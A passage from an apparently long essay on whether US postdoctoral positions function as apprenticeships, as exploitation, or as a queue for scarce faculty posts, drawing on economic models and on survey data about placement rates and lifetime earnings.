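The trained postdoc gives up $90,000 over three years, then earns $120,000 a year, $20,000 more than the untrained postdoc. The higher salary makes up the loss in four and a half years, or about five and a half with interest at 5 percent. The untrained postdoc also gives up $90,000, which the PI receives as extra research, and gets nothing back.

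Postdocs who are being trained and postdocs who are being exploited can receive the same pay, so low pay alone cannot show either training or exploitation. Becker points out that trainees' incomes may look unusually low even when their lifetime incomes are well above average.

Becker's theory justifies a low wage only while the postdoc is still learning. The National Academies committee reported that the postdocs most unhappy about their pay had often been in the job for five or more years, worked almost independently, and already saw themselves as their PI's junior colleagues. Becker's theory would predict this, since they were earning a trainee's wage after their training had mostly ended. The committee recommended limiting postdocs to about five years in total across all institutions. Benjamin Jones's argument that growing knowledge lengthens training could justify a longer period if postdocs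 were still learning in the later years.

Becker also assumes that employers compete for workers. The theory fits the apprenticeships of earlier centuries well, according to *Beyond Becker Training in Imperfect Labor Markets*, and apprentices then often paid fees. The postdoc market is less competitive than the theory requires. The National Academies committee heard from PIs who struggled to find people with the right skills, but it found little competition on salary even for the most desirable postdocs. Most universities followed the NIH scale. A postdoc whose visa depends on one employer also cannot easily leave for a better offer. A PI can therefore pay less than MP − C, in which case part of the gap between a postdoc's pay and productivity is underpayment.

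A rough calculation suggests how much training it would take to explain postdocs' low pay. In 1998, the committee reported, the median postdoc with a recent PhD earned $28,000, half the median for recent PhDs in industry. Suppose a postdoc could produce work worth the industry salary of $56,000. Spending one day a week learning would account for $11,200 of the gap, and the PI's teaching would have to account for the other $16,800. If an hour of the PI's time cost $60, that would be more than five hours of teaching per postdoc each week. Some PIs surely teach that much, but a PI with eight postdocs could not, so the cost of training probably does not explain the whole gap in most large groups.

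### Paying to do science

Scientists' preferences may explain part of the gap. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, the economist Scott Stern (2004) tested whether scientists accept lower salaries for jobs that give them more freedom to do and publish science.

Simply comparing salaries across jobs is misleading because the best researchers tend to get both the highest salaries and the most freedom. Suppose a strong biologist has an offer of $100,000 from a company that lets its scientists publish and one of $110,000 from a company that does not. A weaker biologist has a single offer of $85,000 from a company that does not. The job that allows publishing pays more than the $97,500 average of the other two, yet the strong biologist would have to give up $10,000 to take it.

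Stern avoided the problem by studying postdoctoral biologists who had received several job offers before accepting one. In its simplest form, the method is to estimate

w(i,j) = a(i) + b·s(i,j) + e(i,j)

Here w is the salary that employer j offers scientist i, s measures how much science the job allows, and e is the error. The term a(i) is a constant for each scientist that absorbs how good employers think that person is, so b is estimated only from differences among offers to the same person. Stern found that b was negative, meaning that jobs allowing more science paid less. This held when he left out academic offers, so the result does not just reflect the difference between universities and companies. It did depend critically on including a(i).

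These biologists were choosing what to do after a postdoc. But if they had the same tastes a few years earlier, some of them knowingly gave up money to work in a university laboratory, and to that extent nobody exploited them. This supports the defense of low pay more than the apprenticeship view, because a person can accept low pay for the pleasure of doing science and learn nothing that a later employer would value. Their willingness to accept less also gives PIs a reason to offer less, which is close to Stephan's explanation. And the freedom is worth less to a postdoc who spends the week on aims that the PI chose.

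### A trial before a long commitment

A postdoc position can also be useful as a trial, even if no one teaches the postdoc anything. A university that hires a tenure-track professor may keep that person for thirty years, and a doctoral thesis is weak evidence of how someone will lead a group, since the supervisor often supplied the question, the money and the equipment. Several years of work in a different laboratory are better evidence. The postdoc also finds out whether the field and the daily work of research suit them.

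New PhDs' reasons for taking postdocs partly fit this account. In *Enhancing the Postdoctoral Experience*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the committee's chair, Maxine Singer, cites a 1997 federal survey in which 43 percent took a postdoc to deepen their research skills or get more training, 13 percent to train outside their PhD field, and 18 percent to work with a particular person. Another 18 percent could find no other job, and 8 percent gave other reasons.

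The committee's guide describes a fictional physicist, Carl, who discovers during his postdoc that he enjoys teaching as much as research. His PI suggests a career at a teaching college. The committee comments that PIs often have to accept a postdoc based on a brief impression or someone else's opinion, that mismatches occur, and that changing course does less harm than spending years in the wrong job.

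A trial period works only if someone tells the postdoc the result. The committee wrote that a PI must tell postdocs if they lack the aptitude for research. Of the 30 universities and medical schools that responded to its survey, 14 required no formal performance review of postdocs, five required one, and four left it to the PI. Of ten companies, government laboratories and research institutes, seven required regular reviews. The sample is small, but its universities include several of the largest employers of postdocs.

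The postdoc also needs information about the PI. The guide profiles a real postdoc it calls Joe, who asked only a laboratory's current members about it before he joined. His experiments failed in the first year, and his PI refused to let him consult other senior scientists. In his third year he had a paper ready, but she held it back because she wanted a bigger story. Joe later learned that he was the fifth postdoc to leave that laboratory without publications or a job. He then found a PI who told him plainly that he was offering one year of support. Within nine months Joe had raised his own funding, and he later worked in biotechnology.

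Trials also become less valuable as they go on, because a PI and a postdoc will learn most of what they can about each other in the first year or two. According to Singer, the median postdoc lasted about two and a half years across all fields and three and a half in the life sciences, where many stayed five years or more. Testing fit can explain a two-year postdoc much better than a six-year one.

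### What a postdoc should learn

According to the National Academies committee, many university postdocs aim to become capable of every step of professional research. A doctoral student usually works within the supervisor's program. By the end of the appointment, a postdoc should be able to design a program, raise money for it, supervise the people who carry it out and publish as senior author.

A postdoc first has to learn to choose problems, which means telling an important question from a routine one, estimating how long an answer will take, and recognizing a dead end. The guide includes a test from the Nobel laureate Herbert Simon, who advised researchers to look for a "secret weapon" that lets them do what others have not managed, such as a new method, an unusual background, or a willingness to put in an extraordinary amount of time.

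The committee also wanted the project to be more than an extension of the thesis. In another of its invented cases, a mathematician joins a bioinformatics group, cannot follow the biologists' reasoning, and takes a semester of biology courses at his PI's suggestion. The rest of the list is closer to management: writing grant proposals, making a budget, supervising students and technicians, and reviewing papers. The committee advised postdocs to find out before they start which part of the work they can take with them, because a new professor needs a project that does not belong to a former PI.

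Most of these skills are general in Becker's sense, because any university would value them. Their value outside universities is less certain. Alma Valencia Camargo, a postdoc with a doctorate in immunology from ETH Zurich, told The Scientist that she spent six or seven months looking for an industry job, and that employers kept telling her that her skills were "not translational enough". Diethorn and Marschke (2022) find that a biomedical postdoc raises later pay when the later job uses similar tasks and lowers it when the tasks differ. If so, some of the training is specific to academic research, though not to any one laboratory. Ginther and Rosenbloom argue that the training has lost value because more postdocs leave for jobs that reward it less.

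### What postdocs say they received

The committee held 39 focus groups around the country with several hundred postdocs, faculty and administrators. Singer reported that most postdocs were gaining valuable research experience and important laboratory skills. But many said they had no training or practice in writing grant proposals, supervising others, running a laboratory, teaching or explaining their work to outsiders. One would expect this pattern from the PI's incentives.

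A few years later Sigma Xi, a scientific research society, surveyed postdocs, and 7,600 answered. Inside Higher Ed reported that most were satisfied with their positions, though the survey's sponsors worried that many were getting little training. Postdocs could be satisfied despite getting little training if they like the work, as Stern's results suggest they might.

*Improving the Postdoctoral Experience* (Davis 2006) used the same survey to examine which conditions were associated with good results. Structured oversight and opportunities for professional development were associated with a broad range of them, while higher pay and better benefits had few measurable effects. Postdocs who wrote a research or career plan at the start were 23 percent more productive than those who did not. This is some of the best evidence that training works when it happens, but it doesn't establish that the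 plans caused the difference. A well-organized postdoc is more likely to write a plan and would probably have published more anyway, and PIs who ask for plans may be better PIs in other ways. If mentoring did make that much difference, its absence from many laboratories is a serious failure of the apprenticeship. Davis notes that, without common standards, postdocs' experiences vary considerably even within one department.

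Career advice has long been a weak point. In a 1999 survey of junior scientists at Berkeley, cited in the National Academies guide, 55 percent said their advisers had encouraged them to pursue academic jobs, and fewer than 1 percent said their advisers had suggested industry, government or the nonprofit sector. By their own account, faculty have since become more open to other careers. *Faculty perceptions and knowledge of career development of trainees in biomedical science* (Watts, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2019) reports that more than 70 percent of respondents at five institutions said they discussed a range of careers with their trainees, but a majority also said they did not know well what skills those careers required. Only about 15 percent of the faculty responded, and they probably care more about the subject than the rest.

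Postdocs in programs that emphasize mentoring report better experiences, though not uniformly good ones. *Leveraging a collaborative consortium model of mentee/mentor training to foster career progression* describes a program that trained postdocs from underrepresented groups to manage their relationships with their PIs. Afterward, 71 percent were at least moderately satisfied with their mentor, but 28 percent were dissatisfied with the career guidance and help with networking. The National Cancer Institute's Cancer Prevention Fellowship Program is more like a formal apprenticeship. *Outcomes of the NCI cancer prevention fellowship program* reports a survey answered by 189 of 261 alumni, 69 percent of whom rated the program at least very beneficial to their networking skills. Only 46 percent said the same about their mentoring skills, although 85 percent now spent time advising students and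 fellows. Alumni who stay in touch with a program and answer its survey are likely to be among its more successful ones.

### Learning from someone else's project

More than 300 postdocs registered for a symposium on the future of research that a group of Boston postdocs organized in October 2014. Afterward, the organizers wrote in *Shaping the Future of Research* (McDowell, Gunsalus et al., 2015) that a postdoc is "often not a training period at all", because experienced researchers spend it working toward the goals of a PI's grant. A doctoral student has a committee of three to five professors and must finish a thesis. A postdoc usually has one supervisor and no list of things to learn, and the training ends when the postdoc takes another job. McDowell and colleagues added that many new professors seemed unprepared to manage people and budgets, so the system did not train even future faculty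 properly. They were describing their own experience and that of their peers, and postdocs who organize a symposium on reform are probably less satisfied than most. But their point about who sets the goals does not depend on how satisfied they were. Research grants pay for most US postdocs, and postdocs on NIH grants spent an average of seven months of the year on the funded project, according to Ginther and Rosenbloom. Some of the other five months may have gone to another of the PI's grants.

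Defenders of the arrangement can reply that carrying out a project also teaches. The experiments planned in a grant application often fail, and the postdoc then has to find out why, decide what to try next and judge whether the original hypothesis was wrong. The committee's guide describes a fictional postdoc whose results, after nearly two years, do not support the laboratory's working hypothesis, and who is reluctant to tell her PI. The PI's job is to notice and to help her decide whether the hypothesis needs to change. Becker's medical intern learns in much the same way, while treating patients.

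The reply is right about how people learn, but it weakens the argument about pay. If postdocs learn through ordinary work, training them costs almost nothing, and by Becker's equation their wage should be close to their full productivity. People may well accept less money for scarce places in a few famous laboratories, but that is a poor explanation for low pay across nearly 70,000 jobs.

Postdocs who carry out someone else's project also miss two of the skills on the committee's list, choosing a problem and raising money, because the PI did both before they arrived. A PI can make up for this by asking the postdoc to draft part of the renewal application, or by handing over a side question that the postdoc can keep working on after leaving. The successful postdoc in the guide, called Sue, had much more freedom. She held a laboratory fellowship, proposed her own research and won the money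 for it. She published 12 or 13 papers in three years, and the institution then hired her. Her adviser had little to do with the research itself, but he supported her and made sure that she spoke at important conferences. Her case fits the apprenticeship view well, but she was not working on someone else's grant.

### What the theory predicts

If postdocs are apprentices, their training should raise their later earnings by enough to make up for the years of low pay. Testing this requires comparing them with people of similar ability who did not do a postdoc. Ginther and Rosenbloom report that postdocs tend to be stronger researchers to begin with, so a simple comparison would overstate the benefit of the training.

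Earnings alone could miss a benefit of training, because a scientist with the tastes that Stern found might use better training to get a lower-paid job with more freedom. The theory therefore also predicts that trained postdocs should more often become independent researchers, who choose their own questions and have the funding or authority to pursue them. Among postdocs, those who got more training should also do better on both measures than equally able ones who got less. Comparisons of people who narrowly won and narrowly missed a fellowship come closest to testing this. A postdoc who ends up neither better paid nor more independent than a similar person who skipped the job gave up income for training that did not work or never took place, unless the chance to do the research was worth the money.

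## The case that postdocs are waiting for scarce posts

People may also take a postdoc, and stay in it, because the job they want is not open yet. On this view, the number of faculty posts matters more than pay or mentoring. Good mentoring can help one postdoc beat another to a post, but more postdocs will get posts only if universities create more posts, and often universities have not. At MIT, the number of tenure-track posts stayed at about 1,000 for 35 years, while postdocs went from being rare to 1.4 for every professor (Andalib, Ghaffarzadegan and Larson, 2018, *The Postdoc Queue*).

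This view is compatible with Stephan's account of the PI's incentives. PIs can fill badly paid jobs partly because the people who take them hope for better ones.

### A large prize for a few

Economists use the word tournament for a contest that pays people by rank, however small the difference in their performance. A tennis player who narrowly wins a final earns far more than the loser. Kahn and Ginther (2017), in *The impact of postdoctoral training on early careers in biomedicine*, apply the idea to biomedical postdocs, who compete for a shrinking chance of a faculty post by showing their ability and commitment through long hours and years of low pay.

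Many postdocs may compete for faculty posts at poor odds if the posts are valuable enough. Suppose a faculty post is worth $600,000 more to a postdoc than the next best career, counting security and freedom as well as salary. While waiting for one, the postdoc earns $30,000 a year less than they could elsewhere for four years, or $120,000 in total. Competing then makes sense if the chance of getting a post is above 20 percent. If universities fill 200 posts a year, up to 1,000 people a year have a reason to compete. If the advantage of a post were $1.2 million instead, 2,000 would, and each would have a 10 percent chance.

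In a pure tournament, halving the cost of waiting has the same effect on entry as doubling the prize. Higher postdoc pay lowers that cost, so it attracts more people without adding posts. In practice, PIs might hire fewer postdocs if they had to pay more, which would limit how many people could enter.

The calculation assumes that people know their odds of getting a post. *U.S. postdoctoral careers in life sciences, physical sciences and engineering* (Denton, Borrego and Knight, 2022) suggests that most postdocs do not expect to be among the majority who miss out. If so, more people will take postdocs than their real chances of a post justify.

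Extra effort also partly cancels out. If every postdoc in a field works ten more hours a week, the field gets more research done, but the same number of people get posts.

### How many successors one professor trains

*Too Many PhD Graduates or Too Few Academic Job Openings* (Larson, Ghaffarzadegan and Xue, 2013) borrows the basic reproduction number, R₀, from epidemiology, where it is the number of people whom one infected person infects. The paper uses R₀ for the number of new PhDs that one professor produces over a career. If the number of faculty posts stays constant, each professor leaves one vacancy, so a graduate's chance of an academic post is 1/R₀. In US engineering R₀ was 7.8, which gives a chance of 12.8 percent. *A Note on PhD Population Growth in Biomedical Sciences* (Ghaffarzadegan, Hawley and colleagues, 2014) estimated one tenure-track post for every 6.3 PhDs, or 16 percent.

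Even a professor with a small laboratory can reach such numbers. One who graduates a doctoral student every four years for thirty years trains seven or eight. Most professors could therefore correctly think that they each train only a few people, even though together they train many times the number that universities can hire.

The ratio, R₀, varies widely by field. In *Competition for engineering tenure-track faculty positions in the United States*, R₀ for engineering rises by about 0.31 a year from 2006, then levels off from 2015 to 2021. The average over the period was 12.1 in biomedical engineering and 2.5 in architectural engineering. It was 17.3 in environmental engineering but 3.7 in departments that combine civil and environmental engineering, so some of the variation probably comes from how universities label their departments.

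A critic in Discover pointed out that the method assumes every PhD wants to be a professor. If some do not, a field can sustain an R₀ above 1, perhaps far above it, and Larson and colleagues did not estimate how many people opt out. The result also depends on the assumption that faculty numbers stay constant. In the earlier example, 300 professors leave ten openings a year and, at 6.3 doctorates per career, train 63 people a year. If universities also add 1 percent more posts each year, there are 13 openings, which is enough only if no more than about a fifth of graduates want one.

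### How the queue works

Larson's approach covers all PhDs and leaves out time. Andalib and colleagues modeled only postdocs, as people in a queue for tenure-track posts. A new PhD joins the queue by taking a first postdoc, stays in it through any change of laboratory, and leaves by getting a tenure-track post or taking any other job. Queueing theorists call leaving for another job reneging, like hanging up while on hold with a call center.

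Let λ be the number of people who join each year, μ the number who leave for tenure-track posts, L the number waiting, and γ the share of those waiting who give up each year. If the length of the queue is steady, as many people leave as join:

λ = μ + γL

A general result called Little's law connects the length of a queue to the average time W that people spend in it:

L = λW

Together these give

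W = (1 − μ/λ) / γ

and the share of entrants who get a tenure-track post is μ/λ. The table applies the equations to an invented field with 200 openings a year.

| | At the start | Entrants rise by half | Entrants rise by half and fewer give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| New postdocs a year (λ) | 1,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Tenure-track posts a year (μ) | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Share of those waiting who give up each year (γ) | 25% | 25% | 20% |
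| People waiting (L) | 3,200 | 5,200 | 6,500 |
| Average years waiting (W) | 3.2 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| Share who get a post | 20% | 13% | 13% |

When entrants rise by half, the queue grows by more than 60 percent, because the extra people can only leave by giving up, but the average wait grows by only about three months. If a quarter of those waiting give up each year, the average wait can never exceed four years, however many people join. It becomes much longer only if people also become more patient. The number of posts therefore strongly affects how many people succeed but has less effect on how long they stay.

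Andalib and colleagues estimated the model with data from the Survey of Doctorate Recipients for 2008, 2010 and 2013. Across all of science and engineering, 17 percent of postdocs reached tenure-track posts, 28 percent of those waiting gave up each year, and the average wait was 2.9 years. In biomedicine alone, 31 percent reached tenure-track posts, though writers on the field often quote the 17 percent. Biomedical postdocs also waited longest, 3.6 years, and were the least likely to give up, at 19 percent a year. This would be expected if people wait longer where their prospects are better.

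Andalib and colleagues say that these estimates are rough. The survey had too little data on people in the first year and a half after their doctorate, so the researchers estimated the number of new postdocs by extending a curve backward from later years. If that number is too high, the chance of getting a post is higher than they calculated. With a fifth fewer entrants, it would be 21 percent rather than 17 percent.

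The word "queue" is also slightly misleading, because a hiring committee chooses the candidate with the best record, not the one who has waited longest. The curve that fits the data implies that a postdoc who has already waited three years can expect to wait just as much longer as someone who has just started. Andalib and colleagues think that waiting raises the standard for everyone. New professors arrive with more publications, so more of them get tenure, and universities have fewer posts to refill.

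### Whether the wait has grown

Postdocs did not become much longer as faculty posts became harder to get, though they should have if scarcity alone set their length. Kahn and Ginther found that biomedical PhDs who started in a postdoc spent an average of 4.5 of their first eight years as postdocs, with no long-term rise among people who graduated between 1980 and 2010. (Ginther and Rosenbloom write that postdocs have become longer, which is hard to reconcile with Ginther's earlier result.) Cheng (2023), in *What's another year?*, finds an average of 2.7 years across all STEM fields, also without much change since 1970.

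Over the same decades, postdocs' chance of getting a tenure-track post fell by more than half. Cheng reports that 40.9 percent of those who earned their doctorates between 1960 and 1980 moved into one, against 18.4 percent of those who earned them between 2000 and 2013. In the queue model, the odds can fall without changing the wait only if people give up a little faster than before. University rules may have pushed some of them out. The Association of American Universities recommended limiting postdocs to six years in 1998, and 70 percent of its members had a limit by 2005.

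Other evidence suggests that some postdocs are waiting. Hur and colleagues expected the extra NIH money to let citizens and permanent residents wait longer, and visa holders less so, partly because an H-1B work visa lasts at most six years. Only the citizens stayed longer, and they did not publish more. That looks more like waiting than training, though permanent residents were just as free to wait and did not stay longer.

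Waiting can be sensible even when the odds are bad. Cheng finds that most people in permanent jobs never move to another type of job, so someone who leaves academic research for a company is unlikely to come back, while a postdoc keeps both options open. Among those who became tenure-track professors, 51 percent of former postdocs went to the most research-intensive universities, compared with 30 percent of those who came straight from graduate school. In biomedicine, a postdoc is close to a requirement. Kahn and Ginther found that only 7.6 percent of people in tenured or tenure-track research jobs had skipped it, and most of those had earned their doctorates before 1995.

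Staying longer does not seem to help, however. According to *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training*, earlier research found no link between longer postdocs and better academic placement.

### What share get a post

Placement rates for postdocs range from under 20 percent to over 50 percent, mostly because researchers count different people and different jobs. Two universities have published detailed figures. *Tracking Career Outcomes for Postdoctoral Scholars* (Silva, Des Jarlais and colleagues, 2016) reports the jobs of 1,431 people who had left UCSF. *Retention, mobility, and successful transition to independence of health sciences postdocs* (Shaaban, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) does the same for 622 at the University of Pittsburgh.

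| Source | Who is in the denominator | Date | Time elapsed | Posts counted | Placement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Ginther | Employed US biomedical PhDs who started in a postdoc | Doctorates 1980–2003 | 10 years after doctorate | Tenured or tenure-track, doing research | 27.4% |
| Kahn and Ginther | The same | Doctorates 2001–2003 | 10 years after doctorate | The same | 21% |
| Andalib and colleagues | Biomedical postdocs with US doctorates | 2008–2013 | On leaving the queue | Tenure-track | 31% |
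| Andalib and colleagues | Postdocs in all science and engineering with US doctorates | 2008–2013 | On leaving the queue | Tenure-track | 17% |
| Cheng | STEM postdocs with US doctorates | Doctorates 2000–2013 | Within 2 years of last postdoc | Tenure-track | 18.4% |
| Silva and colleagues | 899 former UCSF postdocs with a PhD and no MD, working in the US | Left 2000–2013 | Up to 14 years after leaving | All faculty posts and equivalents | 37% |
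| Shaaban and colleagues | 622 former Pittsburgh health-science postdocs, including MDs | Left 2015–2017 | 3 years after leaving | Tenure-track | 23.6% |
| Shaaban and colleagues | The same | Left 2015–2017 | 3 years after leaving | All faculty posts | 34.9% |

The UCSF figure is higher than most of the others because it includes posts off the tenure track and group leaders at institutes such as NIH. Of the 92 people UCSF itself hired as faculty, only 19 were on its tenure track. Silva and colleagues did not know the status of the other 244, who worked elsewhere, but even if all of them were on a tenure track, the tenure-track rate would be 29 percent. On the broader definition, Pittsburgh's 34.9 percent is close to UCSF's 37 percent, although Pittsburgh's former postdocs had only three years to find a post.

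The choice of denominator matters almost as much. The 37 percent figure excludes people who went abroad, and 54 percent of the PhDs among them had faculty posts. It also excludes people with medical degrees, who were even more likely to have such posts. Of all 1,431 people, 640 (45 percent) had a faculty post or its equivalent. The national surveys also miss most people who leave the country and all postdocs with foreign doctorates, so they may understate how often foreign postdocs become professors in any country.

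The rates also differ when they include PhDs who never did a postdoc. *Predicting academic career outcomes by predoctoral publication record* cites an estimate that 14 percent of biological science PhDs hold tenure-track posts five to six years after graduating, which is early for people who spend four or five years as postdocs. *From goal to outcome* follows 654 biomedical PhDs and finds that 24 percent had tenure-track posts after ten years, about a third of them mainly for teaching.

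UCSF is also an unusually strong university, with the second-largest amount of NIH money, and Silva and colleagues expect most other places to do worse. Among UCSF mentors with at least ten former postdocs in the data, placement ranged from 9 to 93 percent. Silva and colleagues draw no conclusions from such small groups, but luck alone poorly explains the top figure. At the overall rate of 45 percent, a mentor with 14 postdocs would have about a 1 in 4,000 chance of placing 13 or more. Some mentors either train people better or attract better people, and their postdocs win posts that others would have had.

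The best evidence that the number of posts determines the share of PhDs who get them is how suddenly that share fell. Kahn and Ginther found that the share of employed biomedical PhDs in tenured or tenure-track jobs ten years after the doctorate stayed near 30 percent from 1990 to 2003, then dropped to about 20 percent by 2005 and stayed there through 2013. Mentoring is unlikely to have become so much worse nationwide in two years. The doubling of the NIH budget, however, ended in 2003, and by then larger classes of PhDs were competing for jobs. Jobs also grew much more slowly than the number of people qualified for them. Kahn and Ginther report that the number of tenured and tenure-track jobs grew by 150 percent between 1981 and 2013, while new PhDs grew by 278 percent, or 102,000 people. The PhD figures must describe all PhD holders, not new ones, because universities awarded fewer than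 8,000 biomedical doctorates a year.

### Whether postdocs wanted a faculty post

All three models assume that postdocs want a faculty post. Denton and colleagues criticize earlier research for making this assumption. They point out that many people take a postdoc without a clear career goal, and that about 11 percent of postdocs work outside universities, in places such as national laboratories and companies, where postdocs tend to be shorter and lead more directly to permanent jobs. Taking a job outside academia is not a failure for a postdoc who never wanted to be a professor.

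Surveys find that most postdocs want a faculty post when they start. Andalib and colleagues cite *The unhappy postdoc*, a 2017 survey by Grinstein and Treister, as finding that at least 71 percent do, with interest declining afterward. If only 70 percent of entrants wanted a post, and everyone who got one had wanted it, the 17 percent success rate rises to 24 percent among those who wanted one. The same adjustment raises Kahn and Ginther's 21 percent for recent biomedical PhDs to 30 percent. The shortage would disappear only if no more people wanted posts than got them.

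Students' career aims are more mixed. Zimmerman (2018), in *Navigating the path to a biomedical science career*, cites a study of 3,800 STEM doctoral students in which 41 percent preferred a job outside academia, 36 percent academic research and 19 percent academic teaching. Zimmerman also cites a finding that 64 percent of postdocs were interested in careers outside academia. That does not contradict the 71 percent, because someone can want a faculty post most and still be interested in other work. The American Society for Cell Biology's *A Must-Read Report in Nature on the Postdoc Glut* reports that 53 percent of students entering biology programs most want a tenure-track research post and that about 8 percent of entering students will get one. Even if all those posts went to students who most wanted them, about one in seven of those students would get one.

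Postdocs who change their minds about a faculty career are hard to classify. One who decides in the third year that a company would be better may have learned something about the work, which is a benefit of the trial period that the apprenticeship view describes. Another may have stopped waiting for a faculty post because the odds seemed poor. A survey of current preferences alone will count both as people who do not want a faculty post.

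Ten years after the doctorate, 35 percent of the former postdocs Kahn and Ginther studied worked in industry, more than had tenure-track posts. Those in industry had spent an average of 4.2 years as postdocs. Andalib and colleagues found no evidence that companies prefer to hire people with postdoctoral training. Four years is a long time to spend in a job that the next employer does not require, so many of these people probably hoped for a faculty post for at least part of that time. Others may have stayed because they liked research, which 72 percent of all the former postdocs were still doing.

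## Whether postdoc years raise later earnings

According to Becker's theory, a postdoc's later pay should rise enough to make up for the years of low pay. In biomedicine it usually does not, at least in the first fifteen years after the doctorate. Kahn and Ginther found that ten years after the doctorate, biomedical scientists who had started in a postdoc earned $12,002 a year less than those who had skipped it.

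### What former postdocs in biomedicine earn

Kahn and Ginther linked the Survey of Doctorate Recipients to the Survey of Earned Doctorates, which covers everyone who receives a research doctorate from a US university. The linked data cover 10,402 people who earned biomedical doctorates between 1980 and 2010. They excluded people who also had medical degrees. They kept only subfields in which more than 60 percent of graduates took a postdoc, because in other fields people often take one for lack of a better offer.

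In the first four years after the doctorate, the median salary was $44,724 for people who started in a postdoc and $73,662 for those who went straight to another job, in 2013 dollars. Kahn and Ginther estimated how pay changed with years since the doctorate, controlling for field, year, demographic traits and rough measures of ability. The gap narrowed over time but remained statistically significant for thirteen years.

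They also added up the losses over the first fifteen years, giving less weight to money that arrives later.

| Sector ten years after the doctorate | Income lost over 15 years | Share of income |
|---|---|---|
| Academic research off the tenure track | $128,297 | 17% |
| Government and nonprofits | $161,142 | 17% |
| Industry | $239,970 | 21% |

*Study recommends changes to postdoctoral science positions* (Diepenbrock, 2017), written for the University of Kansas, reports the loss as three years' pay, which is a fifth of income over fifteen years. Much of the loss comes from lower pay during the postdoc itself. Former postdocs in industry had spent an average of 4.2 years as postdocs, which at the median gap of $28,938 a year would have cost them about $122,000, or half of their total loss. The true share is probably higher, because the median for people who skipped the postdoc includes sectors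 that pay less than industry.

Within each sector, former postdocs' salaries took between eight and fifteen years after the doctorate to catch up with those of PhDs who had not done a postdoc. They did not clearly pull ahead, and catching up does not make up for the earnings already lost. There was too little data to show what happened after fifteen years. The estimate for tenure-track research was also unreliable, because only 17 people in the sample had earned a doctorate after 1995 and reached such a job without a postdoc.

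Kahn and Ginther conclude that most biomedical PhDs would be better off financially if they skipped the postdoc and that their results do not fit a model of investment in skills. Ginther told Diepenbrock that the postdoc "only prepares students for academic careers".

### Other fields

Cheng studied 135,599 people with doctorates across science and engineering and found that each year as a postdoc went with about $3,700 less in annual earnings. In Cheng's 2021 draft, the method is to estimate a separate equation for each year a after the doctorate, up to thirty:

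Y(a) = α(a) + β(a)·P + ε(a)

Y is salary in 2015 dollars, P is years spent as a postdoc, and ε is the error. The estimates hold constant field, graduation year and job type. The thirty β values average −$3,730, so without discounting, one extra postdoc year costs about $112,000 over thirty years, and the average postdoc of 2.7 years costs about $300,000.

In Cheng's study, former postdocs started their permanent jobs on pay at least as good as that of people who had skipped a postdoc. Those in tenure-track posts earned $2,908 more over the first three years than people who went there straight from graduate school. But they started later, and the higher pay did not make up for the earnings they had already lost. Averaged over thirty years, people with postdoc experience earned $5,333 a year less in tenure-track posts, $10,626 less in other academic jobs and $13,549 less in industry. Cheng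 infers that people take postdocs mainly because they want to stay in research. The estimates are rough, because the data had no employment information for 35 percent of the years after people's doctorates and almost no measure of individual ability.

Engineers lose less. Main and Wang (2019), in *Is Postdoctoral Training Linked to Faculty Careers and Higher Salaries*, used the same two surveys to follow 5,104 engineers. Within three years of the doctorate, the median salary was $71,025 for those with a postdoc and $92,755 for the rest. By twelve to fifteen years, the medians were $124,025 and $129,950. Former postdocs in industry took about nine years to close the gap, and those in tenure-track posts had no significant gap. If the early difference of $21,730 shrank steadily to nothing over nine years, the total loss would be about $98,000.

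Engineers' smaller pay cut probably explains part of the contrast with biomedicine. In the early years, engineers who did a postdoc earned 77 percent as much as those who didn't, compared with 61 percent in biomedicine. But Main and Wang identified postdocs by the plans people reported at graduation. Some of those people may never have taken the job, and others had already left it by the first salary survey, which would make the cut look smaller than it was.

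The pattern also appears outside the United States. Research Professional News' *Switch between academia and industry leaves qualified workers in the lurch* describes a Danish study that measured salaries twelve years into people's careers. PhDs who had taken temporary university postdocs often earned less than their peers. The largest gap was in the health sciences, between those who went straight into permanent jobs and those who took a temporary one and later left academia.

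### Counting postdoc years as experience or as schooling

Economists usually explain a salary by a person's schooling and work experience. Postdoc years could count as either, since a postdoc is a paid job that people also take to learn. The same salary data can show that a postdoc lowers or raises later earnings, depending on whether those years are counted as schooling or experience.

Suppose a company pays a new biomedical PhD $80,000 and adds $4,000 for each year in industry. One graduate joins immediately, and two others join after five-year postdocs. The company sees no value in what one of the former postdocs learned, but pays the other $8,000 a year more for their training.

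| | Joined at once | Postdoc, no added value | Postdoc, added value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting pay in industry | $80,000 | $80,000 | $88,000 |
| Years in industry, ten years after the doctorate | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Pay ten years after the doctorate | $120,000 | $100,000 | $108,000 |
| Gap if postdoc years count as experience | | −17% | −10% |
| Gap if postdoc years count as schooling | | 0% | +8% |

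If postdoc years count as experience, the economist compares people with the same number of years since the doctorate, so both former postdocs are compared with a colleague who earns $120,000. If the years count as schooling, the economist compares people with the same number of years in industry. The colleague earned $100,000 after five years in industry, so the penalty disappears or becomes a gain.

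Diethorn and Marschke (2023), in *Task Mismatch and Salary Penalties*, ran both comparisons on biomedical PhDs who graduated between 1981 and 2007. Their controls were stricter than Kahn and Ginther's. They compared people who graduated in the same field and year, and accounted for differences between the universities that trained them.

| How they counted | Academia | Academic research off the tenure track | Industry |
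|---|---|---|---|
| As experience, including pay during the postdoc | −6% | about −10% | −21% |
| As experience, only pay after the postdoc | no significant gap | +16% | −16% |
| As schooling, only pay after the postdoc | +10% | +23% | no significant gap |

Across all sectors, the penalty was 14 percent with postdoc pay included and 12 percent without it. In industry, excluding postdoc pay reduces the penalty from 21 to 16 percent, and counting the postdoc years as schooling removes the rest.

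The comparison by years since the doctorate is the right one for a new graduate deciding whether to do a postdoc, because the five years pass either way. It should include pay during the postdoc. The comparison that treats the postdoc as schooling is better for finding out whether employers value what the postdoc taught. It cannot show that the postdoc paid off, because people who stay in school longer also give up earnings and need higher pay afterward to recover them. A postdoc who enters industry on the same salary as a new graduate has recovered none of the lost earnings. Even in academia, where former postdocs earned about 10 percent more at the same career stage, they were 6 percent behind once the postdoc years were counted.

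In an earlier draft of *Task Mismatch and Salary Penalties*, Diethorn and Marschke (2021) say that classic human capital theory does not settle which approach is right. They propose looking at the tasks people performed in training or at work.

### Skills that the next job does not use

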